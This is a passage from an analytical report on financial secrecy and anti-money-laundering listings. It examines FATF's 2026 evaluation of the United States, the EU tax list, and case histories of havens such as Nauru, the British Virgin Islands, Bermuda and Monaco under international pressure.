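Banks were more likely to ignore or refuse customers who suggested a risk of terrorist financing. Otherwise the customer's risk made "almost no difference" to their willingness to open an account. Companies from known havens received replies at almost the same rate as others, but the banks that replied to them followed the identification rules less often. About a third of the replies that asked for documents did not specify that the documents had to identify the beneficial owner, so a representative's passport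 might have been enough. The companies claimed yearly revenue of $500,000, $3 million or $30 million, but higher revenue did not influence the banks either.

This fits poorly with the theory of market enforcement, but it does not refute the payment studies. A bank's software may slow transfers even if the staff who open accounts mostly ignore where a company is registered.

In 2020 and 2021 the researchers also repeated the company test, with 5,400 approaches drawn from a larger pool of more than 6,000 agents. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compares the two rounds with a record of financial-secrecy laws in 61 jurisdictions from 1990 to 2015. On paper, even the worst jurisdictions had stricter laws by 2015 than most of the best had in 1990, and many havens had overtaken the large economies.

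In the first round, havens had stricter laws and their agents performed well, but the new rules adopted worldwide do not seem to have made companies more transparent over the following decade. Agents' performance may even have declined. These results are preliminary, and some of the apparent decline could come from emailing a different pool of agents in the second round. David Lewis, then the FATF's executive secretary, was no more optimistic. He said in 2019 that the checks expected of banks had "a 100% failure rate" and too often became a matter of ticking boxes.

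## Who is listed and who is not

In the experiments, company-formation agents in Delaware, Wyoming and Nevada were among the least careful in the world, yet the United States has never been on FATF's grey list. FATF's first full evaluation of the country in ten years, published on 1 December 2026, gave it the lowest possible mark for ownership transparency, but FATF still did not list it.

### What FATF found in the United States

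The evaluators, who visited in March 2026, rated the effectiveness of the United States high or substantial on nine of the 11 outcomes, and found its laws compliant or largely compliant with 30 of the 40 Recommendations. Some of the evidence appears in ABC Color, a Paraguayan newspaper, which reports that American courts convicted 6,441 people of money laundering between 2021 and 2025 and that the authorities recovered more than $18 billion. It also reports that TD Bank paid about $3.1 billion in penalties after it failed to report suspicious transactions promptly.

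The United States received two low marks. One was for supervising businesses outside finance, because American lawyers, accountants, estate agents and company-formation agents still have no comprehensive anti-money-laundering duties. The other was for ownership transparency, which FATF had also marked low in 2016.

The United States had nearly solved the ownership problem. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021, and from January 2024 companies had to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime unit. In response, FATF raised its rating of American law on company ownership from non-compliant to largely compliant, as *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024) reports. In March 2025 the Trump administration exempted American companies from reporting, and in August 2026 it made the exemption permanent. FATF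 has now lowered the rating to partially compliant.

The exemption covers every company formed in the United States, even if foreigners own it, according to Mondaq's *US Corporate Transparency Act Beneficial Ownership Reporting Permanently Curtailed* (2026). Foreign companies that register to do business there still have to report, but they can leave out American owners. If a Russian oligarch bought a flat in Miami through a Cayman company registered in Florida, the company would have to report him to FinCEN, but a Delaware company would not. The rule therefore gives foreigners who want secrecy a reason to choose an American company over a Caribbean one.

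Pycraft (2026), in *FATF US evaluation 2026*, a commentary by a writer on offshore finance, quotes the evaluation at length. FATF estimates that 11,667 foreign companies a year will have to report, whereas the original rule was meant to cover 32 million companies. The first figure is yearly and the second is a total, so they are not quite comparable, but the register has plainly lost nearly all its coverage. FATF also says that the United States did not show that the narrower rule matches the country's risks.

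FinCEN had received about 15 million reports from American companies before the exemption, and it plans to delete the information about Americans. It argues that deleting data the new rules would not have required serves privacy, data security and public trust. Nearly two dozen states have sued, arguing that the administration has illegally repealed an act of Congress on its own, according to Law360's *AGs Sue To Block Treasury Rule Ending Shell Co. Reporting*.

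Despite the exemption, American banks must still identify the beneficial owners of companies that open accounts (WilmerHale, *FinCEN Proposes Revisions To Beneficial Owner Information Collection*, 2026). But a Delaware company that only owns a house, or keeps its money in Cyprus, may never deal with an American bank. The banks have also lost a database they had hoped would help with these checks, according to Sanneh's *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks* (2026).

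### Why two low marks do not lead to a listing

FATF refers a country to its review group only if the country does badly across much of the evaluation. The table compares the United States with Canada, whose evaluation FATF published in September 2026. The Canadian figures come from Legal 500's *A Passing Grade With Homework* (2026).

| Test for referral | Number needed | United States | Canada |
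|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations marked non-compliant or partially compliant | 15 | 10 | 4 |
| Outcomes marked low or moderate, at least two of them low | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| Outcomes marked low | 6 | 2 | 0 |

Under the remaining test, a country is referred if it gets three bad marks on the six Recommendations that FATF singles out, which don't include company ownership. A country that didn't know who owned any of its companies could get a single low mark for it, which is never enough for a referral. The United States could have had low marks on five outcomes and still avoided referral on its outcomes, provided the other six were high or substantial.

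A single low mark does put a country in enhanced follow-up, where FATF placed the United States. Canada had fewer good outcomes but no low marks, and got only regular follow-up. It was one moderate outcome and one partially compliant Recommendation short of enhanced follow-up. This status is easy to confuse with "increased monitoring", the official name of the grey list. A Turkish news report, *FATF, ABD'yi artırılmış izlemeye aldı; kurumsal şeffaflıkta eksiklikler sürüyor*, said that FATF had put the United States under "increased monitoring".

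The United States now has three years to carry out a list of actions, including ending the exemption for American owners. If it does not, FATF's procedures provide for a high-level mission to meet American ministers, then a public statement that the country falls short of the standards. FATF's president can also raise the question of suspending US membership. These steps would embarrass Washington, but none would automatically put the country on the grey list, and FATF decides by consensus in a plenary where the United States has a seat.

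Enhanced follow-up has had mixed results. The low rating in 2016 may have helped persuade Congress to pass the 2021 act, but it did not stop the Treasury from drastically weakening the rules four years later.

### Fair weighing or a blind spot

FATF's defenders can argue that a listing should describe a country's whole system. The United States convicts launderers, fines banks, and returns money to foreign victims. The evaluators also accept that American investigators can identify the owners of companies in complex cases. A country with nine good outcomes out of 11 is very different from Haiti, and a bank would learn little about either from a list that included both.

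Critics can reply that launderers can exploit a single gap in a country's system. A Colombian trafficker who wants to hide who owns a hotel needs only one country where he can buy an anonymous company, however good its marks on everything else. Americans made more than 5 million company-formation filings in 2025, so a gap in the United States affects far more people than the same gap on an island. FATF says its revised process ensures that the lists target the countries posing the greatest risk to the international financial system, but its tests for referral count bad marks without regard to a country's size.

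FATF also takes ownership seriously when smaller countries reach the review group. When it grey-listed Kuwait in February 2026, an accurate register of owners was one of only three items left on Kuwait's plan. Kuwait had reached the review group because its overall evaluation was poor, so FATF followed its rules in both cases.

The American marks can therefore be fair even though the list is a poor guide to secrecy. The tests measure how well a country polices crime overall, not how much secrecy it sells to foreigners, which is what makes it a secrecy jurisdiction. The OECD reached a similar view of American secrecy in its own review of information for tax purposes, which was independent of the money-laundering evaluation. *OECD Asks US To Fix Beneficial Ownership Transparency* (Pinner, 2026) reports that the OECD found the United States only partially compliant on ownership information,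 partly because of a "deficient" definition of owners in tax filings.

### The stricter test that members blocked

FATF considered closing this gap in a review of its rules that began in 2019. Under one proposal, a FATF member with a single low mark on any outcome would have gone to the review group and faced grey-listing if it did not fix the problem within 12 months. The United States would have failed this test in 2016, as would Canada, Austria, China and Saudi Arabia.

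Britain and several regional bodies supported the proposal, but other members blocked it, which takes only three or four objections because FATF works by consensus. Britain risked little by supporting the proposal, since its 2018 evaluation contained no low marks. Members also rejected a proposal to add the two Recommendations on the ownership of companies and trusts to the six that FATF singles out. The United States is now partially compliant on both, so under that rule one more bad mark on any of the original six would have meant a referral.

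Giles Thomson, who led the British delegation at the time, said publicly that FATF dealt well with countries whose whole systems were weak but had no real means of making large countries regulate their lawyers and estate agents. He is now FATF's president. When FATF published its evaluation of the United States, he called the American system strong and in many respects world-leading, and urged the country to close the gaps that let people hide who owns companies.

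The members did tighten some rules that apply to themselves. They lowered the number of poor ratings on the Recommendations needed for a referral from 20 to 15, and the 2024 criteria send any member that fails the tests straight to active review, whatever its size. But the blocked proposals are the best evidence that the tests are too lenient on secrecy in rich countries, because some of the governments that blocked them would have failed under them.

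### The EU's tax list

The EU has published a list of uncooperative tax jurisdictions since December 2017. Officials from the member states screen countries outside the EU on whether they exchange tax information, avoid harmful tax breaks and companies with no real activity, and adopt the OECD's measures against profit shifting. Countries that fall short but promise reforms go on a separate watch list. Member states have agreed to penalise listed countries, for example by refusing tax deductions for payments to them.

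In October 2025 the list contained 11 names: American Samoa, Anguilla, Fiji, Guam, Palau, Panama, Russia, Samoa, Trinidad and Tobago, the US Virgin Islands and Vanuatu. Three of these are American territories. The United States was not listed, although the criteria include exchanging bank data under the OECD standard, which it has never adopted.

The EU's list covers only countries outside the EU, so no member can appear on it. The EU can argue that it has stronger tools for its own members, which have to obey its laws and courts. In 2016 the European Commission ordered Ireland to recover up to €13 billion in tax from Apple, and the EU's highest court upheld the order in 2024. No listed island has had to collect a comparable sum. But the Commission acted under state aid rules, which restrict governments from favouring particular companies and don't stop them from offering a low rate to everyone.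 New EU tax laws need unanimity, so Luxembourg or Ireland can veto them.

In 2019 the charity Oxfam applied the EU's criteria to its own member states and concluded that Cyprus, Ireland, Luxembourg, Malta and the Netherlands would all be on the list. In the same month the European Parliament said that these five, along with Belgium and Hungary, had traits of a tax haven.

The result depends heavily on how one reads the criteria. All five exchange tax information and take part in the OECD's work on profit shifting, so the dispute is about fair taxation. The EU checks for companies with no real activity mainly in places with a corporate tax rate at or near zero. An island with a zero rate therefore has to show that its companies do real work. Malta would be spared that test because its official rate is 35 per cent, although foreign shareholders can usually claim back six-sevenths of the tax,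 which leaves 5 per cent. Oxfam instead looked for economic signs of profit shifting, such as royalty and dividend payments that were very large for the size of the economy. The five would probably pass the EU's test as written, but several would struggle to pass if it were applied according to its purpose, which is to catch places that attract profits without the activity behind them.

### EU members on the grey list

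FATF has no rule that protects EU members from listing, and it has grey-listed four. Greece was listed in 2010, Malta from June 2021 to June 2022, Croatia from June 2023 to June 2025, and Bulgaria from October 2023 to October 2026.

Malta's case is close to the American one. Under its action plan, Malta had to show that its information on company owners was accurate and that it punished companies that gave false information. Malta already had a register of owners, and FATF wanted it to work better. The United States has since exempted its own companies from its register.

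None of the four is among the EU's largest economies. Luxembourg, Ireland, the Netherlands and Cyprus have never been on the grey list. This does not prove favouritism, because a financial centre can have well-run controls against money laundering and still help multinationals avoid tax. FATF's evaluators do not mark a country down for low tax rates.

The EU also keeps a list of countries with a high risk of money laundering, which largely follows FATF's. Banks in the EU must check business with the listed countries more closely, but this list too covers only non-members. When FATF grey-listed Malta, a bank in Paris therefore had no new legal duty to check its Maltese clients more closely.

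### Switzerland, Britain and Russia

Switzerland, the classic secrecy jurisdiction, has never been on either of FATF's lists. The EU put it on its watch list in 2017 because some of its cantons taxed foreign profits at special low rates. The OECD had identified regimes of this kind in 2000 but had not managed to end them. Swiss voters approved a reform in 2019 that abolished the cantonal regimes, and the EU then cleared the country. The EU's list can therefore lead a rich neighbour to change its tax law, at least one that isn't a member and sells half its exports to the EU.

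In 2018 FATF rated Britain's ownership transparency "substantial", although its companies registry still did not verify the identity of the people who filed information. Britain's company-formation agents had also done badly in Sharman's test nearly a decade earlier. In 2025 FATF grey-listed the British Virgin Islands, over which Britain has powers it rarely uses. Britain can thus have a clean record while companies in its territories serve clients who want more secrecy than London offers.

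Britain's EU membership may once have protected its territories too. The EU put the Cayman Islands on its tax list in February 2020, less than three weeks after Britain left. The official reason was that Cayman had not adopted rules for investment funds in time, and the EU removed it that October, after Cayman had adopted them. The timing suggests that membership mattered, but one case is not enough to tell whether Britain would have prevented the listing.

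FATF (2026) still lists Russia as a member but notes that its membership has been suspended since 24 February 2023, the first anniversary of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Ukraine has repeatedly asked FATF to blacklist Russia, without success. A suspended member loses its say in FATF's decisions, but FATF does not ask banks to treat that country's payments differently. The EU, whose members were already united against Russia, added it to the EU tax list in February 2023.

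The difference arises partly because FATF's members include China, India and Saudi Arabia as well as the Western countries, and any few of them can block a listing. Suspending Russia was easier to agree on because it was a response to the war and required no finding about Russian banks.

### Lobbying for and against a listing

Governments lobby both for and against listing individual countries. The United States persuaded FATF to grey-list Pakistan in June 2018 by nominating it for review. As of early 2023, this was the only listing that had resulted from another government's nomination. Pakistan stayed on the list until October 2022, by which time it had cracked down on people who financed terrorism.

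Japan reportedly tried to get Myanmar off the black list in 2026 but failed, which was likely under the consensus rule. FATF instead drew attention to extensive fraud and online scams in Myanmar, according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026).

The most valuable lobbying may be over the tests for listing. Nobody has to defend the United States when the tests never lead to a proposal to list it. A government also attracts much less attention by blocking a stricter test than by defending a named country.

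### Where the listed countries are

Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* (2025) counted the countries on the grey and black lists by region in June 2025. The table adds a count from the lists of 30 October 2026.

| Region | June 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 12 | 4 |
| Middle East | 4 | 6 |
| Asia and Pacific | 5 | 6 |
| Americas and Caribbean | 4 | 4 |
| Europe | 2 | 1 |
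| **Total** | **27** | **21** |

Africa's share of the list fell from 44 to 19 per cent in 16 months, as eight African countries left and none joined. The 2024 criteria, which give the poorest countries less priority, probably partly explain why none joined, but not why eight left, because those countries had to finish their action plans first.

Insight Threat Intelligence considers the lists to fall disproportionately on the Global South. None of the 65 countries that FATF listed between 2010 and 2020 belonged to the G7, though a random draw of 65 from 200 countries would also have had a 6 per cent chance of missing all seven. Argentina, Indonesia, South Africa and Türkiye, all larger emerging economies and members of both FATF and the G20, have been listed at some point. Only 28 of the 65 were in the bottom half of the world by GDP, fewer than a random draw would be expected to give. The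 lists seem to fall hardest on middle-sized economies outside the rich world, which were big enough to pass FATF's old size filter.

Differences in evaluation results explain much of this. AML Intelligence (2022) reports that 43 per cent of FATF countries achieved high or substantial effectiveness in the last round, against 14 per cent of the countries in regional bodies. A researcher looking for bias would therefore have to compare countries with similar marks. The tests for entering the process are numerical, which leaves little room for favouritism. Favouritism could more easily affect decisions that rely on delegations' judgement, such as whether a country has "largely addressed" an action or how long it can miss deadlines. It could also affect the evaluations, if evaluators are gentler with countries whose officials will later evaluate their own.

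Insight Threat Intelligence also tested the effect of the lists statistically. In seven of eight versions of its model, terrorism was still increasing in listed countries three years after FATF listed them. It calls the results preliminary, but uses them to question whether listing improves security. The results could also mean that FATF is correctly listing countries where terrorism is a real and growing problem, and the data cannot show which explanation is right.

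### A ranking with the United States first

The Tax Justice Network publishes a very different ranking, the Financial Secrecy Index. It gives each jurisdiction a secrecy score out of 100, based on laws about such things as bank secrecy, company ownership and exchange of information. It then combines the score with the jurisdiction's share of the world's financial services for foreigners:

**Index value = secrecy score³ × ∛(share of the world market)**

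Suppose a large country has a secrecy score of 60 and 20 per cent of the market, while an island has a score of 80 and 0.1 per cent. The large country's index value is about 126,000 and the island's is about 51,000. The large country ranks higher, although its laws are less secretive, because its market share is so much larger.

In the 2022 edition the United States ranked first, followed by Switzerland, Singapore, Hong Kong and Luxembourg. FATF has never put any of the five on its lists. A poor country with weak police and few foreign clients, such as South Sudan, matters a lot to FATF but has hardly any weight in an index of this kind.

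The index is a poor guide to where a thief would register a company, because it gives so much weight to size that Germany and Japan ranked above the British Virgin Islands in 2022. The Tax Justice Network answers that the index measures how much each place contributes to secrecy worldwide, not which place is most secretive. That is a fair answer, but people who quote the ranking often leave it out.

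The ranking also depends on the choice of formula. If the index multiplied the score by the market share directly, without the cube root, the large country in the example would have more than 80 times the island's index value. If it ignored size, the island would rank higher. Some indicators, such as whether multinationals must publish their accounts country by country, have little to do with hiding ownership. The Tax Justice Network campaigns for country-by-country publication, so a country that disagrees with that policy gets a worse score.

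Like FATF's ratings for technical compliance, the secrecy scores mostly describe laws. The experiments with company-formation agents showed that such ratings can be weak predictors of what agents do. The index also uses FATF's evaluations as an input, so the two are not fully independent.

The index, the OECD's review, the experiments and FATF's own low mark, though, all show weak ownership transparency in the United States. Only the grey list omits the country, because FATF's tests give ownership transparency so little weight. A bank that used the list to decide which companies need a closer look would check a British Virgin Islands company more carefully than a Delaware one, even though the Virgin Islands agent is more likely to know who owns the company.

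## Case histories of havens under pressure

A small haven that exempted its own companies from reporting their owners, as the United States did, would risk a FATF review. Havens therefore have less policy autonomy than large countries, but they differ a lot in how much of it they have kept. Nauru lost all of its offshore banking business, while Bermuda expects record revenue.

The table compares the cases by giving rough answers to five questions: whether the haven could refuse, chose how to comply, kept its business, gained a say in the rules, and could reverse course.

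| Haven | Could it refuse? | Did it choose how to comply? | Did it keep its business? | Did it gain a voice? | Could it reverse course? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nauru | For about four years | Barely | No | No | No |
| Switzerland and Liechtenstein | Until 2009 | Yes | Mostly | Switzerland already had one | Only at great cost |
| Cayman and British Virgin Islands | So far, on public registers | Yes | Too early to tell | Some, in London | Partly |
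| Bermuda and Barbados | Yes, but at a loss | Yes | So far | A seat, with little influence | Yes, but at a loss |
| United Arab Emirates | Perhaps | Partly | Yes | Little | Not without risking a new listing |
| Monaco | Hardly | Partly | Too early to tell | No | Not without risking a new listing |

### Nauru and its 400 banks

Nauru, a Pacific republic of about 12,000 people, used to sell bank licences to foreigners. About 400 banks held one, and the US Treasury said they all gave the same small wooden building as a main address. They were shell banks, which have no real office anywhere and no supervised parent bank. In 2000 FinCEN warned American banks that money laundering was not a crime in Nauru, and that its offshore banks did not have to identify their customers or keep records of transactions. A criminal could buy his own Nauru bank and open an account in its name at a larger foreign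 bank, so that the larger bank dealt with another bank instead of with him.

FATF put Nauru on its old list of non-cooperative countries in 2000 and later called for countermeasures. From late 2001, American law barred banks from serving shell banks, directly or through another foreign bank's account. FinCEN's *Advisory Updated Issue 21A*, issued in January 2002, still stated that American banks did not have to curtail legitimate business with Nauru. Fifteen months later, the Treasury proposed to ban American banks from holding accounts for any financial institution in Nauru. The only comment on the proposal came from Nauru's government, according to FinCEN's *Withdrawal of the Notice of Proposed Rulemaking Against the Republic of Nauru* (2008).

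Nauru gave way in 2004. Its Corporation Amendment Act let every offshore banking licence expire and barred renewal, and the country made money laundering a crime. FATF withdrew its countermeasures that October and took Nauru off the list a year later. The US Treasury never put its proposed ban into force, but did not withdraw it until April 2008.

Nauru had the population of a small town and could not have inspected 400 banks whose owners lived abroad, so it could comply only by closing them. It kept a smaller offshore business. In November 2005, the cabinet minister Kieren Keke told RNZ that Nauru had a registry for offshore companies that met international requirements (*Nauru says Australian banks set to return*, 2005).

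Some of the banks outlived their licences. The International Chamber of Commerce's *Black listed Nauru banks re-emerging* quotes one of its investigators, who saw blacklisted Nauru institutions reappear and try to disguise their origins. Nauru earned nothing from them. Its parliament could still issue 400 new licences, but that would not revive the trade, because American law now bars shell banks from every country from holding accounts in New York.

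Two decades later Nauru's only bank, the Australian firm Bendigo Bank, decided to leave. In December 2024 Australia and Nauru signed a treaty to ensure that Nauru would not risk being "de-banked again", according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Nauru-Australia Treaty*. Australia announced that the Commonwealth Bank of Australia would replace Bendigo, and promised A$100 million in budget support over five years and A$40 million for policing and security.

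In return, the two governments must agree on any outside involvement in Nauru's security, banking and telecommunications, according to the Australian Foreign Minister's *Nauru-Australia Treaty*. The Associated Press report in Newsday (2024) calls this an Australian veto. The requirement covers only Nauru's industries, so Nauru gets no similar say over Australia's. *Friends to all*, an article in the Australian think tank publication The Strategist, stresses that the two governments designed the deal together and that Nauru could have taken a different approach. These accounts don't link Bendigo's departure to the old listing, but they do show that a country with one bank has to bargain whenever that bank wants to leave.

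### What Switzerland kept

Switzerland and Liechtenstein resisted sharing bank data until 2009, and FATCA then pushed them towards automatic exchange, but they still had some choice over what to give up. Switzerland gave up most of its bank secrecy for foreigners but kept it for residents. Swiss banks now send data on a client living in France to the tax authorities every year, but not on a client living in Zurich. The secrecy article in the 1934 banking law remains in force. For its own residents, Switzerland relies on a 35 per cent withholding tax on Swiss interest and dividends, which they get back if they declare the income.

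The wealth business survived. Several years after Switzerland agreed to automatic exchange of account information, it ranked second in the 2022 Financial Secrecy Index, which is based partly on market share. Banks in both countries still depend heavily on managing foreigners' money, although clients who wanted only to hide it had reason to leave.

Switzerland also had a say from the start, as a founder of FATF and a member of the OECD, while Liechtenstein belongs to neither. Membership gave Switzerland more time than the havens had, but it did not save bank secrecy once access to American markets was at stake. A future Swiss parliament could end the exchange of data, but Swiss banks would then face FATCA's 30 per cent tax on their American income, and the EU could return the country to its watch list or add it to the main one.

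### Public registers in the British territories

The Cayman Islands and the British Virgin Islands have less legal sovereignty than Nauru, since the British Parliament can legislate for them. The Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018 required ministers to draft an order by the end of 2020 that would impose a public register of beneficial owners on any territory without one. Eight years after the act, neither territory has a fully public register, and the British government has not forced them to open one.

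The two territories have instead opened their registers to people who can show a "legitimate interest". The British Virgin Islands did so on 1 April 2026. Mondaq's *Navigating The New Legitimate Interest Access Regime For BVI Beneficial Ownership Information* explains the procedure. A journalist who wants to know who owns the company behind a flat in Miami, for example, applies to the registrar, pays $75 and explains her interest. Unless the registrar rejects the application, he notifies the company's agent, who has five days to object and five more to file a case against disclosure. If the agent doesn't object, she should get an answer within 12 days. If she succeeds, she learns the owner's name, month and year of birth, nationality and type of control. Either side can appeal.

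The agent's notice can hinder anyone investigating crime, since a guilty owner may learn of the inquiry and move his assets. Owners can also ask in advance for an exemption, for instance if they fear kidnapping. The registrar collects data on people who own 10 per cent or more of a company, but applicants can see only those with at least 25 per cent, according to Mondaq's *Beneficial Ownership Reporting Update In B.V.I*. If five partners own 20 per cent each and none has control in another way, a journalist who applies will see none of them, though the registrar has data on all five.

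Britain has accepted this for now. In an answer of 30 November 2026 (UK Parliament, *Cayman Islands*, 2026), the minister Uma Kumaran said that fully public registers remained the goal but that access for people with a legitimate interest was "an acceptable step". She wants the territories to make progress on direct access for British authorities before a summit on illicit finance in 2027. She also said that hostile states can exploit opaque companies in the British Virgin Islands, and that ministers were considering how to get law enforcement the information it needs. Her answer was firmer than a letter from that February, which described a "collaborative partnership" with the territories (UK Government, 2026).

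The territories' position improved in 2022, when the EU's highest court ruled against unrestricted public access to ownership registers because of its effect on privacy. Mondaq's *AMLD6 And Beneficial Ownership Central Registers* explains that EU countries had until July 2026 to adopt rules that base access on legitimate interest. The EU rules are more generous, since they presume that journalists, academics and campaign groups have a legitimate interest. Even so, the territories can now argue that London is asking them for more than France or Ireland has to provide.

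The territories differ in how much they depend on finance and on British money. Discover Montserrat's *Joint Ministerial Council Communique 2026* (2026) notes that Montserrat does keep a public register. Montserrat registers few foreign companies and needs British money to balance its budget, so it risked little by agreeing and more by refusing. The British Virgin Islands and the Cayman Islands live largely from finance and can fund their own budgets.

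The British Overseas Territories influence British policy informally. Their leaders meet British ministers every year to negotiate a joint statement, and in 2026 they secured a promise that Britain would engage with any territory that wants to revise its constitution (FCDO's *UK-Overseas Territories* (2026)). The same statement affirms the territories' right to self-determination and Britain's commitment to defend its sovereignty over them. If the British Virgin Islands closed their register again, Parliament could impose a public one, and FATF, which grey-listed them in 2025, would have another reason to criticise them. They have more freedom to decide how widely to open the register, because FATF requires access for the authorities but not for the public.

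Cayman has meanwhile tightened enforcement. Legal 500's *Cayman Islands Clarifies Beneficial Ownership Fines* (2026) describes rules from October 2026 that require the registrar to consider how serious a breach is, how long it lasted and how far it damaged the register's accuracy when deciding on fines. These rules matter more to the police than to journalists.

### Bermuda's new tax, and Barbados

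Bermuda is also a British territory, but no one ordered it to introduce a corporate income tax. Its parliament passed the island's first in December 2023. Since 1 January 2025 the island has charged 15 per cent on the Bermuda profits of groups with revenue of at least €750 million (PwC's *Corporate* (2026)). Smaller foreign firms still pay no corporate income tax.

Bermuda could have refused to adopt the tax, but France would then have collected it from French groups. Bermuda chose an ordinary income tax over a domestic top-up tax. The income tax covers only groups within the scope of the minimum tax, and other countries count it towards the 15 per cent. Bermuda has no plans to tax the low-taxed foreign subsidiaries of groups based there. In December 2025 it added tax credits that return some of the money to certain businesses, within the limits the minimum tax sets.

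Bermuda's government expects the tax to raise $753.2 million in 2026–27, or 37 per cent of its $2.03 billion revenue, according to Caribbean Today's *Bermuda's Government Says Revenue For The Fiscal Year Will Exceed Two Billion* (2026). That is nearly $12,000 for each of the island's roughly 64,000 residents. The Royal Gazette found that the government had estimated about $187 million for the year before and had already committed more than $15 million to contracts for the agency that collects the tax.

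Bermuda may have lost some business. The Royal Gazette (2026) reports that the number of exempted companies, which foreigners set up mainly to do business outside the island, fell by 6.8 per cent in 2025 to 9,791, after staying between about 10,300 and 10,600 for five years. The timing fits the new tax, but the official data don't show why the number fell, and most of these companies probably belong to groups too small to owe the tax. International business still generated more than 40 per cent of the island's employment income in 2025.

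Bermuda could repeal its corporate tax, but it would have to replace the revenue. Government of Bermuda's *2026/27 Budget posts $472M surplus, cuts payroll taxes* (2026) announced lower payroll taxes and the repayment of $605 million of debt. Without the corporate tax, and with all else unchanged, the $472 million surplus would be a deficit of about $280 million. Premier David Burt called the receipts volatile and said it would be irresponsible to fund everyday spending with them. Under a new rule, at least 70 per cent of the net receipts over any three years must go to interest, debt reduction or savings (The Royal Gazette). If the government keeps to the rule, a later government could lose the revenue without having to cut schools or hospitals. That could matter if American groups, which since January 2026 may pay less in a haven without such a tax, start to leave.

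Barbados, an independent state, had already shown that a government has some choice in how it complies. When the OECD objected to its special low rates for foreigners, Barbados cut the rate for local firms to 5.5 per cent or less, so that everyone paid a low rate. In 2024, after the minimum tax deal, it raised the general rate to 9 per cent and added a domestic top-up tax that brings large groups to 15 per cent. The United Arab Emirates followed with a domestic top-up tax in 2025. Independence gave Barbados no visible advantage over Bermuda, since each had the same reason to collect the tax before France could.

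The United States and Barbados both belong to the Inclusive Framework, which approved the global minimum tax rules by consensus, but small members did not shape the main terms. The United States won an exemption by threatening a retaliatory tax, and Barbados could make no comparable threat.

### The United Arab Emirates and Monaco

FATF grey-listed the United Arab Emirates in 2022 and removed it in February 2024. The economist Nasser Saidi, a former official of Dubai's financial centre, argues in *Grey list removal is milestone for investor confidence* (2024) that money kept coming in throughout. In 2023 the country ranked second in the world, after the United States, for announced greenfield projects, in which a foreign firm builds a new operation. Foreign ownership of shares on Abu Dhabi's exchange rose by 35 per cent that year.

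These figures show that the IMF's estimate of the average loss is a poor guide to what happens to a rich oil exporter. They do not prove that the listing was harmless, because announced projects are only plans, and energy prices were high in 2022, so investment might have grown even faster without the listing. The Emirates probably could have tolerated the grey list for years. They reformed anyway, which fits the theory that governments comply partly to protect their reputation. The country is not itself a FATF member, but it belongs to the Gulf Cooperation Council, which is.

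Monaco is much more exposed to its neighbours. Before FATF took it off the grey list in October 2026, Monaco toughened penalties for banks that break the rules, gave its courts and financial investigators more resources, and tried to seize more criminal assets.

Monaco's removal from the FATF grey list has not ended the pressure, because it is still on the EU's separate list of high-risk countries. It can come off that list only if the European Commission decides to remove it (Brodie 2026, *Monaco finally exits FATF Grey List in major victory for Principality*). Banks in Nice and Milan must therefore keep checking business with Monaco more closely, although FATF no longer sees a reason to monitor it. Monaco has no vote in either body. It could choose the details of its reforms but could not bargain over whether they were enough.

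### Coercion or a trade

All of these places kept their parliaments, and the independent ones kept their recognition as states. The havens and the large countries disagree about what those parliaments can still decide, and so do scholars. On one view, independence is only a formality if outsiders write the standard and exclude anyone who rejects it, because parliament can then vote only on a text it cannot change. On the other view, a government that gives up one law to keep access to foreign banks is using its sovereignty, as countries do whenever they sign a trade treaty and cut their tariffs.

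The two views differ on what happens to a country that refuses. A country that turns down a trade treaty usually keeps what it had before. In 2003, Nauru could either close its offshore banks or lose access to American banks, and either choice would leave it worse off than in 1999. Krasner makes a similar distinction between contracts, which leave both sides better off, and coercion, which leaves the target worse off whether it gives in or resists. By this test, the United States also coerced Switzerland through FATCA.

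Defenders of the pressure can reply that 1999 is the wrong starting point. They can argue that Nauru never had a right to accounts in New York, that the shell banks did harm in other countries, and that the United States was only deciding what American banks may do. This argument works well for the minimum tax, where France taxes French companies. It is weaker for the 2003 proposal, which would have cut off every financial institution in Nauru, including any that served only islanders. Exclusion that goes far beyond the harmful trade no longer looks like a country regulating its own banks.

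The cases also count against the claim that havens keep only formal sovereignty. The pressure fell mostly on laws that havens had written for foreigners. Switzerland kept secrecy for its residents, and Bermuda still taxes small firms at zero. Legal status doesn't explain which havens kept the most freedom either. The British Virgin Islands, a British territory, have put off public registers for years, while Nauru, an independent state, lost its main offshore business in four years. Money, economic alternatives and a patient government in London mattered more than statehood.

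The trade view fits Bermuda best. Bermuda gave up a zero tax rate for large groups, which the minimum tax had made nearly worthless for most of them, and got $753 million a year. The view fits Nauru's 2024 treaty less well. Nauru negotiated that treaty and got money and a bank in return, but it gave Australia a say in its banking and telecommunications, which its own people use every day. The law Nauru passed under threat in 2004 mostly affected foreigners, which suggests that a government can give up more autonomy in a deal it negotiates than under a threat.

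If small states really were trading, they should be able to change their minds as large ones do. The evidence on this point favors the first view. Monaco could not safely weaken its ownership rules as the United States did. Small states also have little say in the terms, even when the terms become easier. In October 2026 FATF agreed to introduce tailored assessments for low-capacity countries, according to The Tribune, but most of those countries are not members and had no vote on the change.

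On balance, the havens kept considerable autonomy over how they govern their own residents but lost most of their power to sell foreign clients the use of certain laws. Poor havens with one product and one bank came closest to being autonomous in name only. Nearly all the havens have a valid complaint about who writes the rules, and governments with no interest in being havens make the same complaint.

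### The bid for a vote at the United Nations

Lyla Latif, a tax lawyer at the University of Nairobi, traces that complaint to the 1920s. In taz's *Juristin über UN-Steuerverhandlungen*, she says that the League of Nations discussed taxing rights when most countries were under colonial rule, so almost all the participants were European states or the United States. They gave the country where a company is resident priority over the country where it does business. The OECD's model treaty kept this emphasis in the 1960s. Under a treaty of this kind, if an Irish company with no office in Kenya sells films online to a million Kenyans, Ireland can tax the profit and Kenya normally cannot.

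African governments led a campaign to move tax rules to the United Nations, where each country has one vote. In 2024 a resolution to start talks on a framework convention passed by 125 votes to nine, with 46 abstentions. Internazionale's *Un accordo sulle tasse può cambiare il mondo* (2026), an article by the economist Thomas Piketty, lists the United States and Argentina among the opponents and the European countries among the abstainers. Negotiators plan nine sessions between 2025 and 2027 and are also drafting two protocols, one on taxing cross-border services and one on tax disputes.

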